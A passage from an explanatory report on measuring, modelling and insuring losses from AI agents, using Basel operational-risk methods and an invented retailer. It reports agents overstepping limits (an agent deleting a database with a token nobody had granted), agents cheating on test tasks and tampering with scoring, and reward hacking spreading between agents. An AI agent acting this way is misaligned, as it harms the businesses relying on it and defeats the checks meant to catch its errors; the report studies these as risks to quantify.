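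The PocketOS incident is harder to classify. The deleted database interrupted the business, which suggests a system failure. But the agent also used a token that nobody had given it for that task, which in a human employee might look like unauthorised activity, a form of internal fraud. Internal fraud requires an intention to break the rules and an insider who took part, and an agent is not a legal person. Recording the deletion as a system failure is reasonable, but it omits the use of the token, which is what other firms could learn most from.

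Firms should therefore record the cause separately from the event type. Similarly, the Committee suggested in December 2022 that banks flag losses from climate risks where feasible, because these losses can belong to different event types. For example, a storm can damage a building, a weather-related power cut can interrupt services, and misleading claims about green investments can lead to lawsuits.

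An eighth type for AI errors would be simpler than a flag, but it would move losses out of the existing types and make comparisons with earlier years unreliable. It would also hide whether the agent had overpaid a customer or closed the shop. A flag avoids these problems, but a plain "AI involved" flag will become less useful as agents take over more work and nearly every loss carries it. More specific causes, such as "model update", "ambiguous rule" or "excessive permissions", will remain informative, and each event should allow more than one. Recording them would also help insurers find the AI losses that they now file under other names.

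### A record for agent losses

The table shows how the retailer might record the refund incident. All entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Causes | Vendor's update; vague refund rule; no daily check of totals |
| Occurred | 2 to 10 March 2026 |
| Discovered | 11 March 2026 |
| Entered in the accounts | March to May 2026 |
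| Agent and model | Version numbers before and after the update |
| Task | Deciding late refund requests |
| Permissions | Could pay up to $500 per refund without approval |
| Actions affected | 1,200 refunds among about 12,300 requests; an estimated 780 wrongly paid |
| Baseline | Current staff practice, which would have paid 35% |
| Overpayment | $109,200 ($84,000 to $134,400 under other readings of the rule) |
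| Gross loss | $124,200, including $15,000 in forensic fees |
| Recoveries | $19,200 from returned goods; nothing yet from the vendor or an insurer |
| Net loss | $105,000 |
| Harm to others | Not yet known; review of refused requests under way |
| Confidence in attribution | High that the update changed the decisions; moderate on how much the vague rule added |
| Related near misses | One, in May: testers stopped an update with a similar fault |

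Banks can often do without a baseline because the correct payment is obvious. If a clerk sends $10,000 instead of $1,000, the error is $9,000. The late refunds had no obviously correct payment to compare against. The agent's task and permissions show how much damage it could have done. With the $500 limit, for example, no single refund could have caused a large loss.

The entry should rate confidence in attribution separately for what the agent did and why it did it. In the PocketOS case, the deletion command is undisputed but the reason for it is unknown, so a single "medium confidence" rating would misrepresent both. The entry should also cite the evidence, such as "replay of 300 requests with both versions", so later readers can judge the rating.

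A near miss causes no loss, but the retailer can estimate what it might have cost. If the update that testers stopped in May had caused overpayments at the March rate, it would have cost about $109,200 over nine days. This estimate belongs in a separate field, because adding it to actual losses would make a firm that tests its updates look worse than one that does not.

The Committee expects more descriptive detail for larger losses, and the same rule is sensible for losses from agent errors. A $30 mistake needs only the fields that software can fill in automatically.

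### How banks' loss records came to affect their capital

Basel II, the Committee's 2004 standards, gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. In the most sophisticated, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank built its own statistical model from its losses, other banks' losses, imagined scenarios and an assessment of its controls. The model had to estimate the capital needed to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

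No bank had close to a thousand years of data, and most had a decade or less, so the answer depended heavily on the shape of the curve the bank fitted to its few large losses. Similar banks could arrive at very different requirements, and supervisors could not easily tell how much of the difference came from risk and how much from modelling choices. In March 2016 the Committee proposed replacing all the existing methods with a standard formula, which it finalised in December 2017. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the Committee wanted to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk.

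The formula starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on its income, expenses and some balance sheet items, mostly averaged over three years. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The total is the business indicator component, or BIC. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €1.47 billion. The required capital is

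capital = BIC × ILM,

where ILM, the internal loss multiplier, adjusts for the bank's own record:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8).

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual net loss over the past ten years. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals e, so the multiplier is 1. For the bank above, this happens when losses average €98 million a year.

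The logarithm and the power of 0.8 both reduce the effect of losses on the multiplier. If the bank's losses doubled, its multiplier would rise only to 1.24, and if they grew tenfold, to 2.08. With no losses it would be 0.54, so a perfect record would reduce the requirement by less than half. One extra loss of €50 million would raise the bank's required capital by about €22 million while the loss remained in the ten-year window.

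### Where regulators ignore past losses

National supervisors may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that capital depends only on business volume. ORX lists Australia, the EU and the UK among those that have chosen this, although the UK's rules do not start until 1 January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use loss history. India had issued rules that include it but had not confirmed a start date. South Africa's new framework also uses historical losses, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), which gives July 2025 as the effective date.

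The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority gave several reasons for switching the multiplier off. Capital rises too slowly when past losses are very large. Rare, enormous losses vary too much to be good predictors of the next one. Old losses also become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. These objections apply even more strongly to agents. A retailer whose agent has run on four models in two years cannot assume that its oldest losses reflect its current risk.

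According to a report by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, banks with a business indicator above €750 million must still maintain a ten-year loss data set, although past losses no longer affect the formula. In countries that set the multiplier to 1, the Basel standard also requires larger banks to publish their annual losses.

The largest US banks still have to calculate their capital requirements in two ways, once with internal models and once with a simpler method. The simpler method usually produces the higher figure, which determines how much capital they need. In 2023, regulators proposed a version of the Basel formula in which the multiplier could never fall below 1, so a bank's loss record could have raised its capital requirement but not lowered it. In March 2026, they replaced that plan with one that drops the multiplier (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).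 Federal Reserve staff wrote that the model-based rules had added "complexity and burden without commensurate benefits" (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, 2026).

The 2026 plan would still require an independent risk function that collects and reports loss data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. The Bank Policy Institute and its allies asked for more time to adapt to the data requirements. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). The vote is scheduled for 10 December (Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

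A retailer has no use for the capital formula, whose numbers regulators set for banks. But like a bank, it has reason to keep the records, because they show which mistakes recur, how much those mistakes cost and how long they go unnoticed. This is true even if the records cannot predict the retailer's worst year.

### Sharing loss records between firms

A single bank has few very large losses, so banks pool their records. Members of ORX, an association they own, submit their losses under common definitions and receive anonymised data from the whole group. The Bank Policy Institute describes ORX as the largest operational risk association in financial services, with loss data going back to the early 2000s. ORIC International runs a similar scheme for insurers.

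Firms that use agents could do the same, but they would need to agree on more than banks do, starting with the baseline. Otherwise one retailer could report the refund loss as $168,000 and another as $109,200, and the gap would look like a difference in risk.

The pool would also have to recognise shared causes. If one model update causes losses at 50 retailers, each correctly records one event, but all 50 events come from the same failure. Anyone estimating accumulation risk needs the model version and date to connect them. Those details make anonymity difficult, since a handful of companies supply most of the models and members may already be in dispute with one of them. A consortium could replace the version number with a code that matches across members without revealing the provider, although a well-known outage would still be easy to recognise from its date. The consortium would also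 have to remove duplicates when a vendor and its customer both report the same loss.

### Losses that never reach the record

Employees have reasons not to report mistakes, such as the fear of losing a bonus or creating evidence for a lawsuit. Where a bank's loss history affects how much capital it must hold, it also saves money by recording fewer losses. The Basel rules partly counter this by requiring an independent review of the data. A bank that fails the data standards must hold at least 100% of its BIC, so it cannot benefit from a multiplier below 1.

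Some losses are legitimately missing from the accounts because a supplier paid for them. Under the Basel rules, when an outside supplier pays for the consequences of its own mistake, the bank has no operational loss. If the retailer's vendor directly compensated customers who were wrongly refused, the retailer's accounts might show no loss even though its agent had failed. The retailer should still record the event and enter its own loss as zero.

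A firm can estimate how many errors it has missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose the retailer's staff report 60 agent errors in a quarter, and a separate check of payment data finds 45, of which 27 are also on the staff's list. The check therefore found 45% of the errors staff reported. If it was equally likely to find the errors staff missed, its 45 errors are also 45% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the lists contain 78 different errors, which leaves about 22 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because large or obvious errors tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

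Late discovery makes recent months look safer than they were. If the retailer usually finds half of its loss events within a month and the rest over the following five, a recent month with four recorded events may be no better than an older one with eight. A manager who compares the two months after changing the agent could easily credit the change with an apparent improvement that disappears as the remaining losses are found.

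Hindsight also distorts the records. Once investigators know that an update caused a $105,000 loss, an earlier complaint about a generous refund looks like an obvious warning, even though it may have been one of hundreds of complaints at the time. Investigators may also become more confident about the cause just because they have repeated the explanation many times. The retailer should leave its first entry and original rating unchanged and add later findings with their dates, so that a reader can see what the staff knew on 11 March and what they learned afterwards.

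The retailer may also want to delete old losses because the model that caused them is no longer in use. Banks may similarly want to exclude losses from businesses they have sold. The Basel rules let a bank exclude a loss from the capital calculation only if its supervisor approves and the bank shows that the loss is not relevant to its remaining activities. By that standard, the refund incident should stay in the data after the vendor retires the faulty version, because a new model could misread the same vague rule and the retailer might again take nine days to notice.

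## Estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be

Suppose the invented retailer's records for the past year contain four loss events, with net losses of $5,400, $30,000, $105,000 (the refund incident) and $150,000, for a total of $290,400. Using that total as next year's forecast is simple but unreliable, because the total would have been about half as much if the largest event had happened a few weeks later. The retailer can make a better forecast by estimating frequency and severity separately, which lets it add outside evidence to each, and then simulating many possible years.

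### Choosing an exposure unit

To adjust last year's four events for growth, the retailer needs an exposure unit, a measure of activity that it can multiply by a loss rate. A car insurer might use miles driven. Insurers usually judge a business by its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider these measures crude, since one firm may occasionally summarise documents with AI while another of the same size runs fleets of AI customer service agents. They would rather measure AI use directly, for example by counting calls to the model.

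The refund agent's losses can be estimated per request, but not all of them become more frequent as requests increase. The refund incident, for example, began with an update. If the retailer handled twice as many requests, it would not receive twice as many updates, but each faulty update would cost about twice as much per day. Growth in requests should therefore raise the severity estimate for such losses.

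Xu and colleagues use a more detailed unit, the episode, which combines a customer, a task, the agent's trace and the assets at risk. They prove that the number of episodes needed for accurate pricing grows with the number of features needed to describe a trace. An agent with one job and limited permissions can therefore build a usable record, while an unrestricted general-purpose agent cannot. Records from different jobs are also hard to combine because the warning signs differ. In coding, drastic actions often signal danger, whereas in customer service a run may fail because the agent did too little. Even within one job, traces only modestly predict which runs will go badly. On 5,000 coding runs, Xu and colleagues' risk score rated a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

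### What a clean test can rule out

Before an agent goes live, tests are the only direct evidence of how often it fails. Suppose a tester runs the refund agent on 3,000 simulated requests and sees no severe failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

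upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean tests.

The retailer receives 500,000 requests a year, so a severe failure rate of 0.1% would mean 500 severe failures a year. To rule out more than three a year, it would need to run 500,000 tests without a severe failure.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. A tester who runs 25 scenarios 120 times each has 3,000 results but has tested only 25 situations, and the agent may fail in others.

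### From test failures to losses

Failure rates in tests vary widely between models. The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, which were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly 80 times the lowest rate.

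Those figures are not loss rates. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, which could be expensive in a real company. An agent that tampers with its own scoring program has also cheated, but may cost nobody anything. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most refund requests don't.

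To get from a test score to a number of losses, the retailer has to estimate several other quantities. With invented figures for everything except the test score, the calculation might go like this:

1. One in 1,000 of the 500,000 yearly requests gives the agent an opening like those in the tests: 500 requests.
2. The agent takes it 8% of the time, the rate for Gemini 4 Neon: 40 requests.
3. Payment limits and staff checks stop three quarters of these: 10 remain.
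4. One in five of the remaining mistakes costs the retailer money: 2 losses a year.

Multiplying 8% by 500,000 would have given 40,000. The test score can also be imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. In the same calculation, that range alone would give between 0.3 and about 2 losses a year.

A low cheating score is also weak evidence of how a model will do on other failures. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in outside content, although several OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated less. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A retailer choosing a model should look for a test of the failures it fears most and preferably run its own tests on past requests.

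An agent's setting can affect its failure rate more than the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did not stop the spread, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

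Testing a single agent could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a team. Errors that spread also come in clusters, so a firm can have a long quiet period and then dozens of failures in a day. If the retailer grouped those failures by cause, as the bank data rules require, they would count as one large loss event, and the clustering would appear as higher severity.

### What public incident reports can add

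Public databases cover many more firms than any one company's records, but they rarely give the number of uses that went well. Because the AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, its count changes with public attention as well as with the number of failures. Trout and colleagues write that academic and nonprofit databases include broad social harms that no insurer would cover and lack the detail needed for pricing. They propose that insurers pool their own claims with public reports, recording the model, the root cause and the estimated loss for each incident.

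*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, is closer to the retailer's subject because it collects complaints about AI agents. Its published set contains 3,607 user reports, mostly from developers' forums and discussion sites. Nobody has verified the incidents, and an AI classifier assigned the categories. It rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of reports, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Destructive actions appeared in 17.2% of reports.

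The share of agent errors that are severe is probably lower than the published 3.4%, because people are much more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misnamed file. If users reported one in ten severe errors but only one in 1,000 of the others, the true share would be about 0.035%, or about a hundredth of the published figure. The collection is more useful as a checklist. After seeing its 237 reports of unauthorised access, for example, the retailer might ask what its refund agent could reach besides the payment system.

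### The incident-to-usage index

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tried to measure incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. It built one index of incidents and another of usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 44% of the previous year's level. After two years they were down by about 80%.

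The incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023: cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double. The company recalculated the ratio of the two indexes with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only when both the database cases and the lawsuits were left out, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to gaps in the companies' early data.

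These checks show that no single series produced the result, but they can't remove a bias that several series share. As AI failures become routine, journalists may cover fewer of them, and businesses have reason to keep theirs private. Either tendency could make incidents per use appear to fall. Measured use can also grow faster than the opportunities for a costly mistake, because newer models process much more text per answer and Google puts AI into every search.

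Some biases instead make the decline look smaller than it was. OpenAI and Anthropic find more violations as they spend more on looking for them, and their disclosures include harms they prevented. Trout and colleagues argue that counting prevented harms has this effect, but it does so only if prevented harms grew faster than the other incidents, because scaling every series to start at 1 removes an overcount that stays at a constant percentage.

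The closest like-for-like comparison gives a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may be hiding some progress. Moderation actions and account bans mostly concern how people use chatbots, but the retailer wants to know how often an agent pays the wrong person.

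The index is therefore weak evidence that errors per use are falling, and the retailer should not cut its frequency estimate by 80%. Even a real decline might not reduce the yearly total. By the index's figures, there were nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023.

### Updating the estimate with the firm's own records

The retailer's four loss events are its most relevant evidence about frequency, but they cover only one year. The retailer can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with an earlier estimate. It assumes that events occur independently at some average yearly rate, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. It describes its uncertainty about that average with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape and a rate, and a mean equal to the shape divided by the rate.

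The calculation from test scores gave two losses a year. Most of its inputs were guesses, and it covered only one kind of failure, so the retailer gives it no more weight than a single year of observation. This corresponds to a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, as if the retailer had already watched for one year and seen two events. To update it, the retailer adds the number of events to the shape and the number of years to the rate:

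updated mean = (2 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 3 events a year.

The updated distribution gives a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 1.1 and 5.8 events a year, a wide range because there is so little data. If the retailer had given its starting estimate the weight of ten years, the updated mean would have been 24/11, or about 2.2. A manager who wants a low forecast can get one by overstating confidence in the starting estimate, so the retailer should write down that estimate and the reasons for it before counting the year's events.

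### Estimating the size of a loss

Most losses are small and a few are very large, so a bell curve fits them badly. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The distribution is defined by its median and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. For the retailer's four losses, the median is about $40,000 and σ is about 1.5. Roughly two thirds of losses should fall between $9,000 and $179,000.

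The average is much higher than the median because the rare large losses pull it up:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = $40,000 × exp(1.125) ≈ $123,000.

One loss in 100 would exceed about $1.3 million. With three events a year, the expected annual loss is 3 × $123,000, or about $370,000. That is more than the retailer lost last year from four events, because the curve includes losses bigger than any the retailer has had. Losses above $1 million make up 1.6% of events but about a quarter of the expected loss.

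The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows. The median is $40,000 and the frequency three a year in every row.

| σ | Average loss | One loss in 100 exceeds | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66,000 | $410,000 | $198,000 |
| 1.5 | $123,000 | $1.3 million | $370,000 |
| 2 | $296,000 | $4.2 million | $887,000 |

Raising σ from 1.5 to 2 multiplies the average loss by 2.4 without changing the typical loss. Four losses are far too few to tell whether σ is 1.5 or 2. The usual 95% confidence interval for σ would run from about 0.85 to 5.6, and at 5.6 the average loss would be more than $250 billion, which is absurd for a retailer.

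The retailer therefore needs other evidence about large losses. Trout and colleagues suggest starting with similar incidents that did not involve AI, since a data breach or a piece of bad financial advice may cost much the same whether a person or an AI caused it. They also suggest red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent fail as badly as possible. If determined testers cannot get the refund agent to pay more than $500 at a time, the retailer can rule out a single enormous refund, but it would still have to consider how many smaller ones the agent could pay before anyone noticed. Wrongly paying all 500,000 requests at an average of $140 would cost $70 million, which is a rough ceiling on a year's wrong refunds.

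### Scenarios and extreme value theory

When records contain no very large losses, a firm can ask experts to imagine some. Typically, several people who know the system describe a specific chain of events and separately estimate its probability and cost. The retailer's staff might consider an update that makes the agent approve almost every request over a holiday weekend while the monitoring system is down.

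Suppose the experts put the chance of a loss of at least $5 million at 1% a year. Under the fitted curve, such a loss would happen about once in 500 years with σ at 1.5 and about once in 40 years with σ at 2. The experts' estimate matches a σ of about 1.8, which gives an expected annual loss of roughly $600,000. Checking the curve this way is better than adding the scenario's cost to the forecast, because the curve already includes some losses of that size.

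Experts can sometimes estimate the frequency of rare events fairly accurately. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power insurers, who estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years when they had very little data. A later study found this to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the time had estimated one per 20,000. But people give recent disasters too much weight and overlook chains of events they have never imagined. A manager who wants to keep using the agent also has a reason to call a scenario impossible. Having each person write down an estimate separately makes disagreements visible, but it doesn't help if everyone has overlooked the same thing.

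Extreme value theory takes a different approach, fitting a curve only to losses above a high threshold. Hydrologists use it to predict the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. For many kinds of data, the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high enough threshold roughly follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ (xi) determines how slowly the probability of huge losses falls. With a threshold of $100,000 and β of $100,000, a ξ of 0.5 gives an average excess of $200,000. Raising ξ to 0.9 increases that average to $1 million. If ξ is 1 or more, both the average excess and the expected loss are infinite.

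Estimating ξ usually takes dozens of losses above the threshold, but the retailer has only two. Lowering the threshold would add data, but ordinary losses would then influence the curve for extreme ones. Pooled data from many firms would help more. The method also assumes that future large losses come from the same process as past ones, which is doubtful if the retailer has since let its agent pay suppliers as well as customers.

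### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues warn that although the incident rate is falling, the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. Air Canada had to pay C$812 over a chatbot's mistake in 2022, whereas Wolf River Electric is claiming at least $110 million from Google. They expect that wrongful death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite research finding that AI's capabilities are improving faster than its reliability, so firms may trust agents with more consequential work before they are reliable enough to do it.

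The trend is plausible, but these cases are poor evidence of its size. Wolf River's figure is only a claim, and neither that case nor the wrongful death suits concern an agent that took actions for a business. The record loss also tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if each new incident is no riskier than the last. With the retailer's lognormal curve, the largest of 100 losses would typically be about $1.6 million and the largest of 1,000 about $4.8 million.

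A better test would compare the share of losses above a fixed amount, such as $1 million, from year to year at firms that use agents for similar work. Public databases lack the dollar figures needed for this. Meanwhile, the retailer can monitor the agent's payment limit, the number of systems it can reach and how long errors go unnoticed, since these determine the retailer's largest loss.

### Simulating a year of losses

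An expected loss of $370,000 doesn't tell the retailer what a bad year looks like. A simulation does, using the frequency and severity estimates together:

1. Draw a yearly event rate from the gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 2.
2. Draw the number of events in the year from a Poisson distribution with that rate.
3. Draw a size for each event from the lognormal distribution.
4. Add up the losses, and repeat for 100,000 simulated years.

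About 9% of simulated years have no losses. Half have losses below roughly $170,000, so a typical year costs less than half the average. One year in 20 costs more than about $1.3 million, and losses in those worst 5% of years average about $2.3 million (the CVaR95). If the retailer fixed the rate at exactly three in step 1, the simulation would ignore its uncertainty about the rate and understate the chance of seven or more events in a year, giving about 3% instead of nearly 7%.

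The retailer can now change one assumption at a time and see how far the expected annual loss moves.

| Assumption | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | $370,000 |
| 1.1 events a year, the low end of the range | $136,000 |
| 5.8 events a year, the high end | $715,000 |
| σ of 2 | $887,000 |
| Controls that limit any single loss to $1 million | $322,000 |

The simulation also treats frequency and severity as independent. Suppose instead that the retailer has a troublesome model in half of all years, with five events a year averaging $180,000 each, and has one event averaging $66,000 in each of the other years. The average frequency is still three and the average of the two severities is still $123,000, but the expected annual loss is $483,000. The retailer should check whether its events were more expensive in the months when it had more of them.

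One year of losses would be a weak test of the retailer's forecast, because a total of either $50,000 or $900,000 would be unsurprising under the original assumptions. Near misses and small errors are much more common, so the retailer can use them to test its frequency estimate within a few months. If it expected 20 small errors a month and finds 60, it should revise the forecast without waiting for a large loss.

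### When updates make the data stale

Every part of this forecast assumes that next year's agent will behave like last year's. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks coding agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, and they expect loss data to lose its value within months. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. A record of the older model's errors could therefore be much too pessimistic about the newer one. An update can also make an agent worse at a particular job, as happened in the refund incident.

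After each update, the retailer can reduce the weight of its old records instead of discarding them all, which would leave it with almost no data. Halving both parameters of its frequency estimate changes the gamma distribution from shape 6 and rate 2 to shape 3 and rate 1. The mean is still three events a year, but the 95% range widens from 1.1–5.8 to 0.6–7.2. If the next six months then pass without an event, the estimate falls to 3/1.5, or two a year. With the old records at full weight, it would have fallen only to 2.4. The retailer has to judge how much to discount the old records, and replaying past requests through both versions can help. If the decisions barely change, the old records should keep most of their weight.

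Severity data often stay useful longer than frequency data. A new model may make more or fewer mistakes, but the average refund, the $500 payment limit and the time staff take to notice a problem can stay the same. If the retailer changes these conditions, for example by giving the agent access to supplier payments, its old severity estimate becomes unreliable even if the model has not changed.

Frequent updates also limit what the retailer can conclude from a record with no severe failures. If the vendor replaces the model every four months, each version handles about 167,000 requests before the next one is installed. Even if staff checked every request and found no severe failures, by the rule of three the retailer could rule out only a rate above about one in 56,000, or nine severe failures a year.

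## Setting an insurance premium

The invented retailer expects to lose about $370,000 a year to its agent's errors. An insurer would not simply charge that amount, because the policy leaves part of each loss with the retailer and the premium has to cover more than claims.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, both applying to each loss event. The insurer can draw many losses from the retailer's fitted curve, apply these terms to each one and take the average. The average loss of $123,000 then divides as follows:

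| Part of the loss | Who pays | Average per event |
|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | Retailer | $33,000 |
| Next $1 million | Insurer | $75,000 |
| Anything above that | Retailer | $15,000 |

Subtracting the deductible from the average loss would give $73,000, which is close to the insurer's average cost per event only by luck. The insurer pays nothing for the 56% of events with losses below the deductible and an average of $170,000 for the other 44%. If σ, which controls how widely losses spread, were 2 instead of 1.5, the subtraction would give $246,000, but the correct figure would be $128,000.

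At three events a year, the insurer expects to pay

3 × $75,000 = $225,000.

The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. If the insurer aims for 60%, the premium is

$225,000 / 0.60 = $375,000.

The remaining $150,000 might cover $116,000 of running costs (broker's commission, testing the agent, handling claims), $25,000 of profit and $9,000 for capital.

The capital charge exists because claims vary from year to year. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically make insurers hold enough capital to survive losses so large that they occur only one year in 200. The retailer's covered losses have a standard deviation of about $345,000 a year. If the insurer has 100 similar customers whose losses are independent, the average claim per customer has a standard deviation of $345,000 / √100, or $34,500. A one-in-200 year is about 2.6 standard deviations worse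 than average, so the insurer needs roughly $90,000 of capital per customer. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the insurer must pay them $9,000 a year per customer.

The retailer still pays about $145,000 a year in deductibles and losses above the limit, so its average total cost with insurance is $520,000, or $150,000 more than without it. A retailer that could comfortably survive a year with $2.3 million in losses, the average for its worst 5% of years, might reasonably decline the insurance. It could also choose a $100,000 deductible, which would lower the premium to about $293,000 but add about $49,000 a year to the losses it pays itself.

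Uncertainty in the forecast makes the premium uncertain too. The same calculation gives a premium of $138,000 with 1.1 events a year, the low end of the retailer's range, and $726,000 with 5.8. Raising σ to 2 gives $639,000, a smaller increase than in the total expected loss, because the limit caps what the insurer pays for the largest losses.

The target loss ratio is uncertain too. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quarter's loss ratios grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Insurers may therefore want a bigger margin in a new market. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, stress losses, expenses and capital. A 60% loss ratio means multiplying the expected loss by only 1.67.

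### A formula that uses tests and usage data

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

The table applies it to the retailer. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Evidence the insurer would use | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents, including ones without AI; attempts to make the agent fail as badly as possible | $75,000 covered per event |
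| Probability | Tests under the conditions the agent will meet at work | 6 events per million requests |
| Exposure | Measured AI use | 500,000 requests |
| System | The agent's design, permissions and safeguards | 0.9, for a $500 payment limit |
| Sector | Cost of similar errors in the industry | 1.0 |
| Accumulation loading | Dependence on suppliers that other customers share | 1.1 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's target | 40%, including running costs |

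The result is about $371,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin has to include them.

Using tests to estimate probability is the least conventional part, since insurers normally take this figure from years of claims. Trout and colleagues argue that tests suit agents better because they measure the customer's own system, whereas industry averages hide differences between two agents built on the same model. Tests also measure the current version of the agent. Their weakness is that converting a failure rate in a simulation into a number of paid losses requires a series of guesses, as the retailer found with its cheating score.

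Exposure is easier to measure. Some car insurers set premiums using data from a device in the vehicle, and model providers could supply similar data about agents. It might include the number of calls to the model, the version in use, whether the customer has switched off content filters, and how often the agent moves money or runs code. An insurer could then notice within weeks that a customer had moved an agent from a small trial to full use. The customer would have to agree to let the model provider share this data with the insurer.

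The system factor lowers the premium for systems with better safeguards. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. For agents, Trout and colleagues would give more credit for defences that separate outside content from the agent's instructions by design than for filters that look for suspicious text, because a creative attacker can get past a filter.

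The factors overlap, though. If the insurer tested the retailer's agent with the $500 payment limit in place, the results already reflect it, and multiplying by 0.9 would count the limit twice. An insurer would have to decide which safeguards to include in the test and which to account for through the discount.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents and has expertise in testing them, so it gains if insurers accept test scores in place of claims data. But claims data are not available. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, examined public material on 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no published figures on how claims had developed for any AI product.

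### Pricing a single run from its trace

Xu and colleagues insure single episodes, each one run of an agent on one customer's task, instead of covering a firm for a year. Their method starts by scoring every action in the trace on five scales:

- irreversibility (α), from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion
- blast radius (β), which measures how many files, records or people the action affects
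- uncertainty (γ) about whether the action is right
- timing (δ), based on the action's position in the run
- attribution (ε), how clearly the logs could prove that the agent caused a loss.

The action's score is

r = α × (w₁s(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε),

where the weights w depend on the type of work and s is a function that converts the blast radius to a number between 0 and 1. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero however uncertain the agent was.

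The risk of the whole run, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score of the worst fifth of actions. The second part is included so that one dangerous action still raises R noticeably when many others are harmless. A standard curve converts R into a probability of loss, p. With the default settings, p is about 5% when R is 0 and 50% when R is 0.5.

The covered loss then applies the policy's terms:

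L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C).

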